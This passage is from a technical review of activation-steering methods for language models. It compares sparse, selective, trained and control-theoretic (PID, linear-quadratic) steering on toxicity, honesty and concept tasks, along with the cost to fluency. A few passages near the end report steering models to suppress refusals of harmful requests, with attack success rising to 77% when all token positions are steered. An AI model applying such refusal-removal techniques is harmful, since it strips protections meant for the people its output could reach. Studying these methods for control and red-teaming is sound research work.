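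In a separate search on the fear task, the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell. Frequency and strength are therefore partly interchangeable, which complicates the case for sparse steering. Lowering $p$ at constant strength also reduced the total amount of steering, so better fluency was to be expected. The researchers did not directly compare steering half the tokens at full strength with steering all of them at half strength.

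The quadratic rule for small strengths would favour steering every token at the lower strength. Steering half the tokens at a strength of 2 does average damage proportional to $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$, compared with 1 for steering all of them at a strength of 1. Random gating would need some other advantage to make up the difference. For example, unsteered tokens might let the model recover between interventions.

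The fluency evidence is also limited. On Gemma, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered. All the main experiments used norm preservation, clamping and a sampling penalty on repeated tokens. Together, these cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. Because the penalty directly lowers repetition, the repetition scores don't measure the effect of steering alone.

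No person or judge model rated the texts. A classifier gave a fear score of 0.98 to one half-steered text that contained the words "something I going to tell me going to be okay".

### Steering only the beginning

At the same $p$, random token steering had a larger effect than block steering, but it also steered more tokens. With a 32-token window and a $p$ of 0.9, block steering steered 27% of Gemma's tokens and reduced toxicity by 0.230, while random token steering reduced it by 0.193 when steering 29%. With a 64-token window and a $p$ of 0.5, block steering steered a similar share of tokens but reduced toxicity by only 0.108, probably because about half the texts received no steering. On this task, it seems better to steer the opening of nearly every text than long stretches of only some texts.

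*One Token Can Be Enough* always steers a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, instead of choosing tokens at random. Across four models and five tasks, this Prefix Steering often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more of the model's general abilities. Sometimes steering a single token was enough. Prefix Steering also controlled the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. The steering had ended well before the answer, but the altered keys and values were still in the cache.

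The paper proves that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can give an attention head exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have produced. The proof covers one layer and assumes the rest of the context is unchanged. It shows how a brief intervention could act like an instruction, but not that the two have the same effect on a whole model.

### Choosing tokens by their activations

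*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the team behind random token steering, tests whether the choice of tokens matters when their number stays the same. Its simpler rule steers a token if the projection of the token's activation onto the steering direction is below a cut-off. The cut-off is set so that a chosen share of tokens, such as 20%, is steered.

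On two models and three target behaviours, this rule and a feedback controller that also takes recent tokens into account both changed behaviour more than random selection of the same share of tokens. The advantage was largest when the rules could steer only a few tokens. The two rules also preserved fluency best among the methods that steer a fixed share. The direction, strength and number of steered tokens were equal, so the difference must come from which tokens each rule selected.

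This rule steers the tokens that are furthest from the target, whereas CAT-PAW's topic rule steers least where the model is unlikely to produce words on the topic. The goals also differ, since a topic word only has to appear where it fits, while toxicity has to be avoided throughout the text. For toxicity, both methods intervene where toxic content is likely.

Herbster and colleagues use a fixed boundary instead of a fixed share of tokens. They train a linear classifier on activations from, for example, 50 pairs of honest and dishonest answers. The classifier supplies both the steering direction and the boundary $m$. Let $\rho$ be a token's projection onto the direction, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ the average projections of the wanted and unwanted answers, and $\sigma_+$ the spread of the wanted ones. Ordinary addition changes every token:

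$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Steer-to-target and steer-to-mirror change a token only if $\rho < m$:

$$\text{target: } \rho \leftarrow \mu_+ + \alpha\sigma_+ \qquad\qquad \text{mirror: } \rho \leftarrow \rho + 2\alpha(m-\rho)$$

The target rule moves all tokens below the boundary to the same point. At a strength of 1, the mirror rule reflects each one to the same distance on the other side. Suppose the averages are 2 and −2, the boundary is 0, the spread is 0.5 and the strength is 1:

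| Projection before | Fixed addition | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Of the two selective rules, the mirror rule barely moves the token at −0.1, while the target rule moves it by 2.6. A token at 0.1 would not move, so a slightly misplaced boundary does more damage under the target rule.

The strengths that worked in practice were much higher than 1. For Llama-3.3-70B, they were 2 to 4 for fixed addition, 24 to 36 for the target rule and 3 to 4 for the mirror rule. At a strength of 36, the target in the example would be 20 instead of 2.5. This is somewhat less extreme than it sounds, because the spread comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than individual tokens, but the tokens that are steered can still be changed a lot.

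### Honesty, compassion and what they cost

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a malicious system prompt and steered the model on prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. A judge model then scored the answers from 0 to 100. They used 112 scenarios to test honesty and 40 prompts to test compassion.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
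| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

All three methods recovered much of the lost behaviour. The selective rules had little advantage in control, and the mirror rule was clearly weaker on honesty. On Qwen3.6-27B, fixed addition scored 80 on honesty, the target rule 66 and the mirror rule 54, at nearly equal coherence. The order was reversed for compassion, where fixed addition scored 71, the target rule 77 and the mirror rule 78.

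The case for selective steering rests more on general ability. Without steering, Llama scored 82.2% on the MMLU exam:

| Method | MMLU, honesty steering | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | about 69% | about 75% |
| Target | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The mirror rule preserved ability best, but it also recovered the least honesty and compassion on Llama. Some of its benefit may therefore come from weaker steering rather than better selection of tokens.

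The target rule's 16-point drop under honesty steering was due to the boundary between honest and dishonest answers, which doesn't necessarily put neutral text on the honest side. Llama's activations on ordinary exam questions tended to fall on the dishonest side, so the rule corrected text that had nothing wrong with it. On Qwen, the same rule changed the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points under honesty steering.

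Toxicity was a more independent test, because Herbster and colleagues had not used it to develop the rules. On Llama, fixed addition raised the non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, compared with 83.1 for the target rule and 79.0 for the mirror rule. But at the strength fixed addition needed for that score, a judge comparing answers to ordinary instructions preferred the steered model's to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time. With the selective rules, the judge preferred the steered model's answers 44% to 53% of the time at every strength tested, where 50% means no loss. The researchers applied steering at a slightly later layer in the preference test than in the toxicity test, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

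Leaving the prompt unsteered made a large difference. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens, honesty on Llama reached just 38 to 42, and compassion reached 62. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts to answer. The results from Prefix Steering also suggest that early activations have a large influence on the text that follows.

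In longer conversations, the methods differed in how much repetition they produced. Over ten turns of compassion steering, fixed addition raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply from about 4% to 18%. Repetition rose less under the target rule and stayed stable under the mirror rule. Coherence also declined over the conversation under fixed addition, but not under the selective rules. In the five-turn honesty conversations, repetition within a reply stayed below 5% for all three methods, though replies under fixed addition reused the most sentences from earlier turns.

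The selective rules add almost nothing to the running time. Generation speed differed by about 1% between steered and unsteered runs, which is within measurement noise.

### Setting the strength from the current activation

*In-Distribution Steering* sets a separate strength for each token and layer. It uses the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the steered activation within the normal range for the target behaviour:

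$$\alpha = \max\big\{a : d(h + a v) \le \epsilon\big\}$$

The distance $d$ from the average target activation is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where activations vary little. The limit $\epsilon$ is the distance within which 95% of the target examples lie. The method first reduces the activations to the few directions in which they vary most, because distances in thousands of dimensions are hard to estimate from limited data.

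In the one-dimensional example above, with an average of 2 and a spread of 0.5, the upper edge of the range is about 2.98 if the projections follow a normal distribution. The steering vector has a length of 4, so a token at −1 gets a strength of 0.995 and a token at 2.2 gets 0.195, which moves both to the edge. Unlike the threshold rules, this method still moves tokens that are already on the desired side, but by less. If steering can't bring an activation inside the range, the method uses the strength that brings it closest.

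The researchers tested In-Distribution Steering on three writing tasks, using six chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their main score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and it is negative if steering makes behaviour worse. In-Distribution Steering averaged 0.55 across the models, compared with 0.32 for contrastive activation addition at a strength of 1 and 0.27 at 1.5. Its average perplexity was slightly higher, at 4.7 compared with 4.3 and 4.6.

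Stronger steering may account for part of the advantage. On Gemma-2-2B, the average strength across layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33, depending on the task, while the fixed method averaged 0.08. The researchers tried only two fixed strengths, so a better-tuned fixed strength might have narrowed the gap.

They also tested MERA, which keeps the projection at or above a floor. On the refusal task, MERA's text often collapsed, with a perplexity of 27.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. However, they had calibrated the floor on a spam text message task, so the result shows how badly a threshold can transfer between tasks and probably understates how well MERA could do with a well-chosen floor.

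Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the sharp boundary with a gradual one. A small classifier at each layer estimates the probability $g(h)$ that an activation comes from unwanted text, and this probability scales the intervention. With an additive steering vector, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h + g(h)\,\alpha v$$

At a strength of 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 moves by $1.8v$ and one with a probability of 0.05 moves by $0.1v$. This scaling also works with other steering methods, because it only sets how much of their change to apply.

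The training data for toxicity had 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences as the target and another 32 non-toxic sentences as a control set. The classifier learns to separate the toxic sentences from the control set. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering the MMLU score by at most 3%. The table gives the toxicity of the output in percent. The LinEAS method learns to rescale and shift the activations of all layers together.

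| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same, dynamically scaled | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| The same, dynamically scaled | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

The best results from three earlier conditional methods, including MERA, were 11.4%, 4.6% and 11.1% on the three models. Dynamic scaling slowed generation by about 2–6% compared with plain addition.

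The perplexity limit applied to Wikipedia text, which the classifier mostly leaves alone. It therefore shows how well the method avoids changing neutral text, but not how fluent the output is when the method steers it.

In an experiment that steered a model away from bananas, plain addition turned a story beginning "Once upon a time" into a passage about computer code, while the scaled version continued a story about an old man and his children. When the prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, the scaled version didn't mention bananas, but it wrote "He lives in the file" and continued with odd mathematical text.

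The best strengths were usually above 1, which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute to how they computed the vector. Suppose toxic tokens have a projection of −5, harmless ones have 0, and a fifth of the tokens in a toxic sentence are toxic. The sentence average is then −1, so a vector based on averages covers only a fifth of the distance a toxic token has to move. On Gemma, they estimated that the distance between toxic and harmless tokens was 2.84 times the distance between the sentence averages.

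### What each method requires in advance

| Method | Information needed to choose tokens or strengths |
|---|---|
| CAT-PAW | A word list and a threshold, or a trained network |
| Stochastic Token Steering | The share of tokens to steer |
| Stochastic Block Steering | The share of texts to steer and the length of the window |
| Prefix Steering | The length of the span |
| Steer-to-mirror | A boundary between wanted and unwanted answers |
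| Steer-to-target | The same boundary, plus the average and spread of the wanted answers |
| In-Distribution Steering | The average and variation of target activations at each layer, and a distance limit |
| Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering | Unwanted and neutral examples, and a classifier at each layer |

In-Distribution Steering is the only one of these activation methods that doesn't also need a general strength setting, although its distance limit has a similar role. Random and prefix steering need no further labelled data once the developer has a steering vector. They also can't misclassify a token, so random steering is a useful baseline for the more selective methods.

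The selective methods work only as well as their examples represent the text they are used on. Herbster and colleagues' classifier had no neutral examples, which probably contributed to the loss on exam questions. The control set in Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering addresses this problem, but neither team tested whether a control set would fix the honesty boundary on Llama. In-Distribution Steering has a different mismatch, because it learns the normal range from the last token of each prompt but applies it to every token the model writes, including punctuation and words in the middle of a sentence.

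## Stability of trained and feedback-controlled steering

Most of the steering vectors described so far are averages, so repeating the calculation on the same texts gives the same vector. Developers can also train a vector by gradient descent, but the result may depend on where training starts, how large its steps are and when it stops. Training is stable if repeated runs reach similar vectors that work about equally well.

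Control engineers use "stable" in another sense, to describe a system whose error settles after a disturbance instead of swinging more and more widely. This kind of stability matters when a developer steers at many layers, because each correction changes the activations that the next layer receives. A repeatable training run can still produce vectors that overshoot when added at every layer.

### Training a vector by gradient descent

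Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, the paper that introduced the AxBench benchmark, describe a simple trained vector. The model's weights stay fixed while the software adds a vector $w$ to every token's activation $h_i$ at one layer. Training adjusts $w$ to make example answers $y$ that show the concept more likely after their prompts $x$:

$$\min_w\; -\sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\; h_i \leftarrow h_i + w\big)$$

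Each training step computes the gradient of this loss and moves $w$ a small step in the opposite direction. Unlike the optimisation in Plug and Play, this training ends before generation begins. AxBench has 144 training examples for each concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them to include the concept, and the other half are ordinary answers from the model to be steered.

Wu and colleagues' method ReFT-r1 trains one vector, $w$, both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. A token with activation $h_i$ scores $h_i \cdot w$, or zero if that is negative. The method averages the $k$ highest scores in the text, multiplies $w$ by this average and adds the result to every token's activation. If the scores are 0, 1, 3 and 5 and $k$ is 2, it adds $4w$ to each activation. Doubling the length of $w$ doubles both the scores and the vector, so the change to the activations quadruples. Training should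 therefore be more sensitive to the vector's length than with plain addition.

Low-rank adaptation also uses gradient descent, but it trains a product of two thin matrices instead of a vector. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Two runs can therefore end with different matrices but the same edit, so a test of repeatability has to compare the matrices' products.

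### When training settles

A developer can apply the same objective to a single example, but the vector may grow without limit. Suppose a wanted token starts with a probability of 0.1, and steering raises its log-odds by $s$. If that token comes next in the only example, the loss is 2.30 at $s = 0$, 0.80 at $s = 2$ and 0.15 at $s = 4$, and it keeps falling as $s$ increases. The length of the vector therefore depends on how long training runs. If the token comes next in four out of five examples, the loss is lowest when its probability is 0.8, at $s \approx 3.6$, and training can converge there.

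Whether $s$ settles depends on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the steps. Near the minimum in this example, each step multiplies the remaining distance by about $1 - 0.16\,\eta$. A learning rate of 5 leaves a fifth of the distance after each step. At a rate of 12, the factor is −0.92, so $s$ jumps to the other side of the minimum at each step and approaches it slowly. Above 12.5, $s$ no longer settles. In a real network, the layers above the intervention can give the loss several minima, and different starting points may lead to different ones.

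Among the preference-based objectives, SPLIT has a margin that limits how far it pushes the two answers apart, which removes one reason for the steering vector to keep growing.

AxBench provides some evidence that training usually produces a useful steering vector. It tests 500 concepts per layer, at two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models. ReFT-r1 was the only steering method competitive with fine-tuning and prompting, although prompting still did best. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the test instructions and scored the method on the other half, so the result depends less on the vector's length after training.

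An average over many concepts can't show whether two training runs on the same concept would produce the same vector. Testing this would require training with several random seeds, learning rates and amounts of data, then comparing the vectors and their effects. Without such a comparison, small differences between objectives are hard to interpret.

Results can vary between runs even when the vector is not trained. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) ran activation addition on Gemma-2-2B five times with 1,000 prompts each. On average, 1.10% of the outputs were toxic, with a spread of 1.80 percentage points. Random sampling of 1,000 outputs would produce a spread of only about 0.3 points, so something else probably differed between the runs, perhaps the vector itself.

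Training can also converge reliably on an unhelpful solution. In one version of Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the steering of every layer together with the gates that set how strongly each token is steered. The main loss measures how far the steered activations of unwanted texts are from the activations of wanted texts. With this loss alone, the gates were close to 1 for all tokens, because the loss did not reward leaving any token unchanged. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing the activations of neutral texts.

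### Layers as steps in time

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers of a model as successive moments in time. The error $e(k)$ at layer $k$ is the average activation of wanted texts minus the average activation of unwanted ones, and the steering $u(k)$ is meant to shrink it. A proportional controller applies a correction in proportion to the current error:

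$$u(k) = K_p\,e(k)$$

Nguyen and colleagues classify activation addition, removal of a direction and Mean-AcT as proportional control. The description best fits the sequential version of Mean-AcT, which steers one layer, measures the difference of means that remains at the next layer and uses it as the next correction. Activation addition computes its vector from unsteered activations, so it never measures the effect of its correction.

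Proportional control has a known weakness. A heater whose output is proportional to how far a room is below its target produces no heat at the target. In a room that keeps losing heat, the temperature therefore settles somewhat below the target. PID steering, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of the standard industrial controller, adds two terms:

$$u(k) = K_p\,e(k) + K_i\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e(j) + K_d\big(e(k)-e(k-1)\big)$$

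The integral term adds up past errors, so it can maintain a correction after the error reaches zero. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces the correction when the error is falling quickly.

To predict the error at the next layer, Nguyen and colleagues approximate each layer by its response to small changes:

$$e(k+1) = A(k)\,e(k) - A(k)\,u(k) + w(k)$$

The matrix $A(k)$ is the average of these responses (the Jacobian) over the example texts. The disturbance $w(k)$ arises because layers respond differently to different texts and their response to a large change is not exactly linear.

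### Steady error, correction and overshoot

The sequence is easy to calculate by hand in one dimension with constant values. Suppose $A$ is 1, the disturbance is 1 and the error starts at 10. The gains are $K_p = 0.8$, $K_i = 0.4$ and $K_d = 0.2$, with $K_i$ or $K_d$ set to zero where the controller doesn't use it.

| Layer | Proportional only | With integral | With integral and derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
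| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 | −2.40 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 1.32 | −4.68 | −3.60 |
| 4 | 1.26 | −4.18 | −4.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | −2.20 | −3.08 |
| 6 | 1.25 | −0.14 | −1.56 |
| 7 | 1.25 | 1.16 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 0.78 |

At layer 2, the proportional controller leaves an error of $(1-0.8) \times 3 + 1 = 1.6$. The integral controller subtracts a further $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, because its sum already includes the initial error of 10, so its error is −2.4. The proportional controller's error levels off at 1.25. The other two controllers eventually bring the error to zero, but first they push the activation past its target. The derivative term reduces the largest overshoot from 4.68 to 4.00, though the error then takes about a layer longer to return to zero.

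A language model has a limited number of layers, so a controller that would eventually converge may not do so before the last layer. If this model ended at layer 4, both more elaborate controllers would leave a larger error than the proportional one.

Nguyen and colleagues' stability condition for the integral controller is

$$q + M K_i < 1$$

where $M$ is the largest factor by which any layer can stretch an error, and $q$ is the same factor once the proportional correction is included. In the example, $q$ is 0.2 and $M$ is 1, so the left side is 0.6. With $K_i$ at 0.9 it would be 1.1, and the swings would grow from layer to layer.

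The condition is correct for a one-dimensional loop like this one, with a constant positive $A$. The proof for the general case contains a sign error, and the condition is not sufficient there because it limits the strength of a layer's response but not its direction. If $A$ is −1, so that each layer reverses the error, and $K_p$ is 1 and $K_i$ is 0.1, the left side is 0.1, yet the error eventually grows by about 9% per layer. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that the error keeps roughly the same direction through the layers of an unsteered model, so such reversals may be uncommon. The theorem for the full PID controller relies on the same condition.

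The predicted pattern appeared in an untrained 150-layer network and in Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Nguyen and colleagues tracked how much of the error still pointed in its original direction. With proportional control, this amount levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term made it dip well below zero before settling near zero, and the derivative term made the dip smaller.

### PID steering on toxic prompts

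Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts, taken from a public collection, that often lead models to write toxic text. They compared it with two versions of Mean-AcT, one that computes all the vectors from unsteered activations and one that works through the layers in sequence. They measured the perplexity of the outputs with a second model, Mistral 7B.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | Perplexity | Llama-3-8B: toxic | Perplexity |
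|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 6.68 | 5.80% | 5.68 |
| Mean-AcT, unsteered activations | 1.12% | 6.81 | 1.78% | 5.45 |
| Mean-AcT, in sequence | 0.68% | 6.97 | 1.21% | 5.71 |
| PID steering | 0.51% | 7.02 | 0.72% | 6.08 |

Proportional steering alone produced most of the reduction in toxicity. Adding the integral and derivative terms lowered it further by about as much as results varied from run to run (0.2 points on Gemma and 0.4 to 0.5 on Llama). The text became slightly less predictable, and MMLU scores fell by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama compared with no steering.

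The choice of gains affected the results much as the theory suggests. On Gemma-2-2B, toxicity dropped sharply as $K_i$ rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. Combining a large $K_i$ with a small $K_p$ made results worse, and adding a small derivative gain reversed most of the decline. The evidence for the derivative term is weak in places. On Gemma-2-9B, where the task was to suppress refusals, raising $K_d$ from 0 to 0.01 improved the score from 76.6 to 78.5, which is equivalent to two of the 104 test prompts.

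When Skifstad and colleagues reran PID steering, it did not consistently beat Mean-AcT. They also point out that it is effectively open-loop. The feedback takes place beforehand, on the averages of the example texts. During generation, the software adds the same stored vectors whatever the current activations are.

### Linear-quadratic control

Skifstad and colleagues' own method measures the activation during generation and takes the later layers into account. It adapts the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering from 1960, and intervenes at every layer on the activation of the last token only. Near a typical activation, they approximate each layer as linear:

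$$\delta_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta_k + u_k$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the deviation from the target. The regulator chooses the corrections that minimise a total cost:

$$J = \delta_T^\top Q_T\,\delta_T + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\big(\delta_k^\top Q\,\delta_k + u_k^\top R\,u_k\big)$$

The terms with $Q$ penalise missing the target, and the term with $R$ penalises large interventions. A calculation that runs backwards from the last layer gives the best gain $K_k$ for each layer. In one dimension, with $A$ and all the weights equal to 1, the last correction removes half of the remaining error, which balances the two penalties. The correction before it removes 60%, because reducing the error earlier also reduces the penalties at the following layer.

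The target is a set strength of the concept. If $v_k$ is the difference-of-means direction at layer $k$, scaled to length one, and $\mu_k$ is the original length of that difference, the target projection is $\lambda\mu_k$. The user chooses $\lambda$, which acts as the steering strength. The feedback rule is

$$u_k = \big(\lambda\mu_k - v_k\cdot z_k\big)\,K_k v_k$$

where $z_k$ is the current activation. If the target is 3, a token with a projection of 1 gets four times the correction of a token at 2.5, and a token at 4 gets a push in the opposite direction. The rule therefore resembles clamping, except that it works from both sides and that $K_k$ adjusts the push for its effect on later layers.

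Computing $A_k$ is slow, so the method computes it once per layer, at the average activation of the wanted texts, and reuses it for all prompts. This works only if a layer responds similarly to different texts. Skifstad and colleagues compared the responses at 50 activations per layer in Gemma-2-2B, on a scale where 1 means the strongest directions of response match fully. The similarity was around 0.8 in early and late layers but lower in the middle layers, where it was about 0.5 even for prompts on a single topic. A linear model is therefore a rougher approximation in the middle layers.

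They also derive a limit on how far the activation can stray from the planned path:

$$\lVert\delta_k\rVert \le \lVert\Phi_{k,1}\rVert\,\lVert\delta_1\rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\lVert\Phi_{k,i+1}\rVert\Big(\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

The matrix $\Phi_{k,i}$ describes how the corrected layers carry a deviation from layer $i$ to layer $k$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is the mismatch between the planned path and what the layer does, and $L_i$ measures how nonlinear the layer is. If the corrections make each layer shrink deviations fast enough, earlier errors fade and the limit on the deviation stays small. In ten trial runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual deviation stayed within this limit at every layer.

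The limit applies to a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the planned path. The steering rule responds only to the part along $v_k$, so the theorem does not directly cover it. The researchers also estimated $L_i$ from the largest values in their samples, and larger values may exist outside them.

### Control and text quality

Skifstad and colleagues built a second PID controller, Setpoint-PID, to separate the benefit of live feedback from that of planning. It measures the error during generation and aims for the same target as the linear-quadratic method. The table gives the share of toxic outputs, with their perplexity in brackets.

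| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16% (8.95) | 5.14% (6.74) | 3.26% (8.30) |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50% (8.70) | 0.72% (7.92) | 3.64% (10.03) |
| PID steering | 0.86% (8.20) | 0.70% (7.59) | 3.52% (8.99) |
| Setpoint-PID | 0.80% (11.68) | 0.66% (8.10) | 0.60% (8.17) |
| Linear-quadratic | 0.18% (12.26) | 0.12% (8.35) | 0.12% (9.01) |

Linear-quadratic steering produced the fewest toxic outputs on all three models. It raised perplexity by 9% on Qwen-2.5-14B and by 37% on Gemma-2-2B. On Qwen-2.5-3B, perplexity more than doubled, from 9.0 to 22.4. On Llama-3.1-70B, toxicity fell from 5.64% to 1.12% and perplexity barely changed. The method made generation 28% slower on Llama-3-8B, while activation addition had no measurable effect on speed.

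Whether planning ahead preserves fluency is less clear. On highly toxic prompts, Setpoint-PID became incoherent at a $\lambda$ of about 2 on most models, while linear-quadratic steering stayed mostly readable at 2.5. But Setpoint-PID also reduced toxicity more at the same $\lambda$, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar toxicity. In that comparison, linear-quadratic steering produced slightly less varied text on Gemma-2-2B and more varied text on Llama-3.2-1B. On Gemma-2-2B, Setpoint-PID at 1.5 left 0.4% of outputs toxic, with 58% of word pairs distinct, while linear-quadratic steering at 2.5 left 1.0% toxic, with 56% distinct. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same settings left 1.0% and 0.8% toxic, with 40% and 48% distinct.

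Steering for truthfulness produced larger gains and larger side effects. Skifstad and colleagues scored answers to questions that invite common misconceptions by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative. For Qwen-2.5-32B, linear-quadratic steering raised this score from 55.3 to 84.7 but lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.8% to 75.4%. Setpoint-PID raised the score less, to 78.5, but lowered MMLU accuracy only to 79.2%.

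Bringing an activation to its target doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. Researchers with access to Gemma-2-9B's activations steered the model against refusal on 104 harmful requests. Steering only the last token eliminated explicit refusals, but the attack success rate was 14% because the model often failed to address the request. Steering all token positions raised the rate to 77%.

### From layers to long texts

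Both stability analyses cover the computation of a single token from the first layer to the last. The computation for the next token starts again at the first layer, with a longer text to attend to. In PID steering, the integral term adds up errors over layers and keeps no record of earlier tokens, so it can't correct a text that gradually drifts. Correcting drift would require measuring the error over the text itself. The feedback controller of Eshraghi and colleagues comes closer to this because it takes recent tokens into account.

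The layers' responses also change as the cache fills with keys and values computed under steering, while the linear-quadratic gains come from ordinary example texts. When Skifstad and colleagues tested unusual inputs, including Japanese and adversarial prompts, the theoretical limit became looser but the actual deviations remained stable. This suggests some robustness to unfamiliar prompts, but a fixed prompt does not reproduce the feedback from a model's own mistakes.

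Random sampling adds another difficulty, since one unlikely token can change the course of the text. Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating sampling as a disturbance, but they leave it out of their planning. Their toxicity tests stopped at 100 new tokens and their truthfulness tests at 50, and all of them penalized repetition during sampling. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how either controller would behave over a whole page.

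Neither error equation contains a term for fluency, so a controller could hold every token exactly at its target and still produce unreadable text. Linear-quadratic steering penalises large interventions, but this protects fluency only indirectly, and the user can still set the target too high. On Gemma-2-2B, Setpoint-PID with a $\lambda$ of 2 removed all toxic output, but the share of distinct word pairs fell from 62% to 26%.

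## What steering costs in fluency and instruction following

A developer who wants a model to write about carrots can steer it, ask for carrots in the prompt, or fine-tune the model on texts about them. Whether steering is worth the lost fluency therefore depends on how much fluency the model would lose if prompting or fine-tuning were used to get the same control. Researchers who made this comparison got results ranging from a slight advantage for steering to a loss of nearly half the text's coherence. Much of that range comes from how they chose the steering strength and measured quality.

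### Adding a concept

Macocco and colleagues compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on four small models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. They tested each model in a base form, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned form, trained further to follow requests. They used 60 concepts, which were everyday categories, such as vegetables and sports, and members of those categories, such as carrots and golf. For every combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from generic prompts such as "Tell a story".

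All three steering methods learned from 400 sentences about the concept, with sentences about other concepts for contrast. Contrastive activation addition adds the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. Inference-time intervention trains a classifier to separate the sets and adds a vector along the separating direction. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts activations so that their distribution resembles that of activations on the concept's sentences. Fine-tuning trained low-rank adapters on the same 400 sentences, and prompting added a line before the request to present the concept as the model's specialty.

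On the base models, fluency and instruction following fell sharply whenever steering brought the concept into the text. Much of the loss came from repetition of the concept's name. Contrastive activation addition had the best balance of the three, and steering was less effective on larger models. Prompting and fine-tuning produced text that was more fluent and more relevant to the concept. For example, when prompted to tell a myth, the fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 began a story about a lone carrot thriving through a long, dark night.

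### Instruction-tuned models

On the instruction-tuned models, the type used for chatbots, Macocco and colleagues found that steering barely raised the concept score above the unsteered model's. Fluency stayed near the top of the scale, but only because the text had hardly changed. The models described a place or told a story as requested, without mentioning the target concept, such as carrots.

Other researchers have steered instruction-tuned models successfully, however. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, first measured how a prompt changes a model's activations. They found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. Their method, A-PSR, learns to imitate this pattern at every layer:

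$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,z$$

Training sets the direction $z$, and $w$ and $b$, which determine how strongly to steer each token. Heyman and Vandeputte tested the method on three character traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They adjusted $\alpha$ until the text reached a chosen coherence on a scale of 0 to 100, and compared how strongly the text from each method expressed the trait, also out of 100.

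| Method and coherence level | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, at a coherence of 80 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Difference of means, at prompting's coherence | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| A-PSR, at prompting's coherence | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

All three models are instruction-tuned, so this training doesn't make a model immune to steering. A-PSR outperformed prompting slightly on the Llama models and clearly on Qwen. Constant vectors trained at every layer scored nearly as high, at 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6. Most of A-PSR's advantage over a difference of means therefore seems to come from training and from steering all layers, not from varying the strength between tokens.

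Steering strength is a likely reason the results differ. Macocco and colleagues report no search over strengths, though they recommend one for anyone who uses inference-time intervention or Linear-AcT. A clear request may also make an unrelated concept less likely from the start, so that the model needs stronger steering. Because they did not establish what effect stronger steering would have had on instruction-tuned models, their finding is best read as a warning that steering settings can fail on such models.

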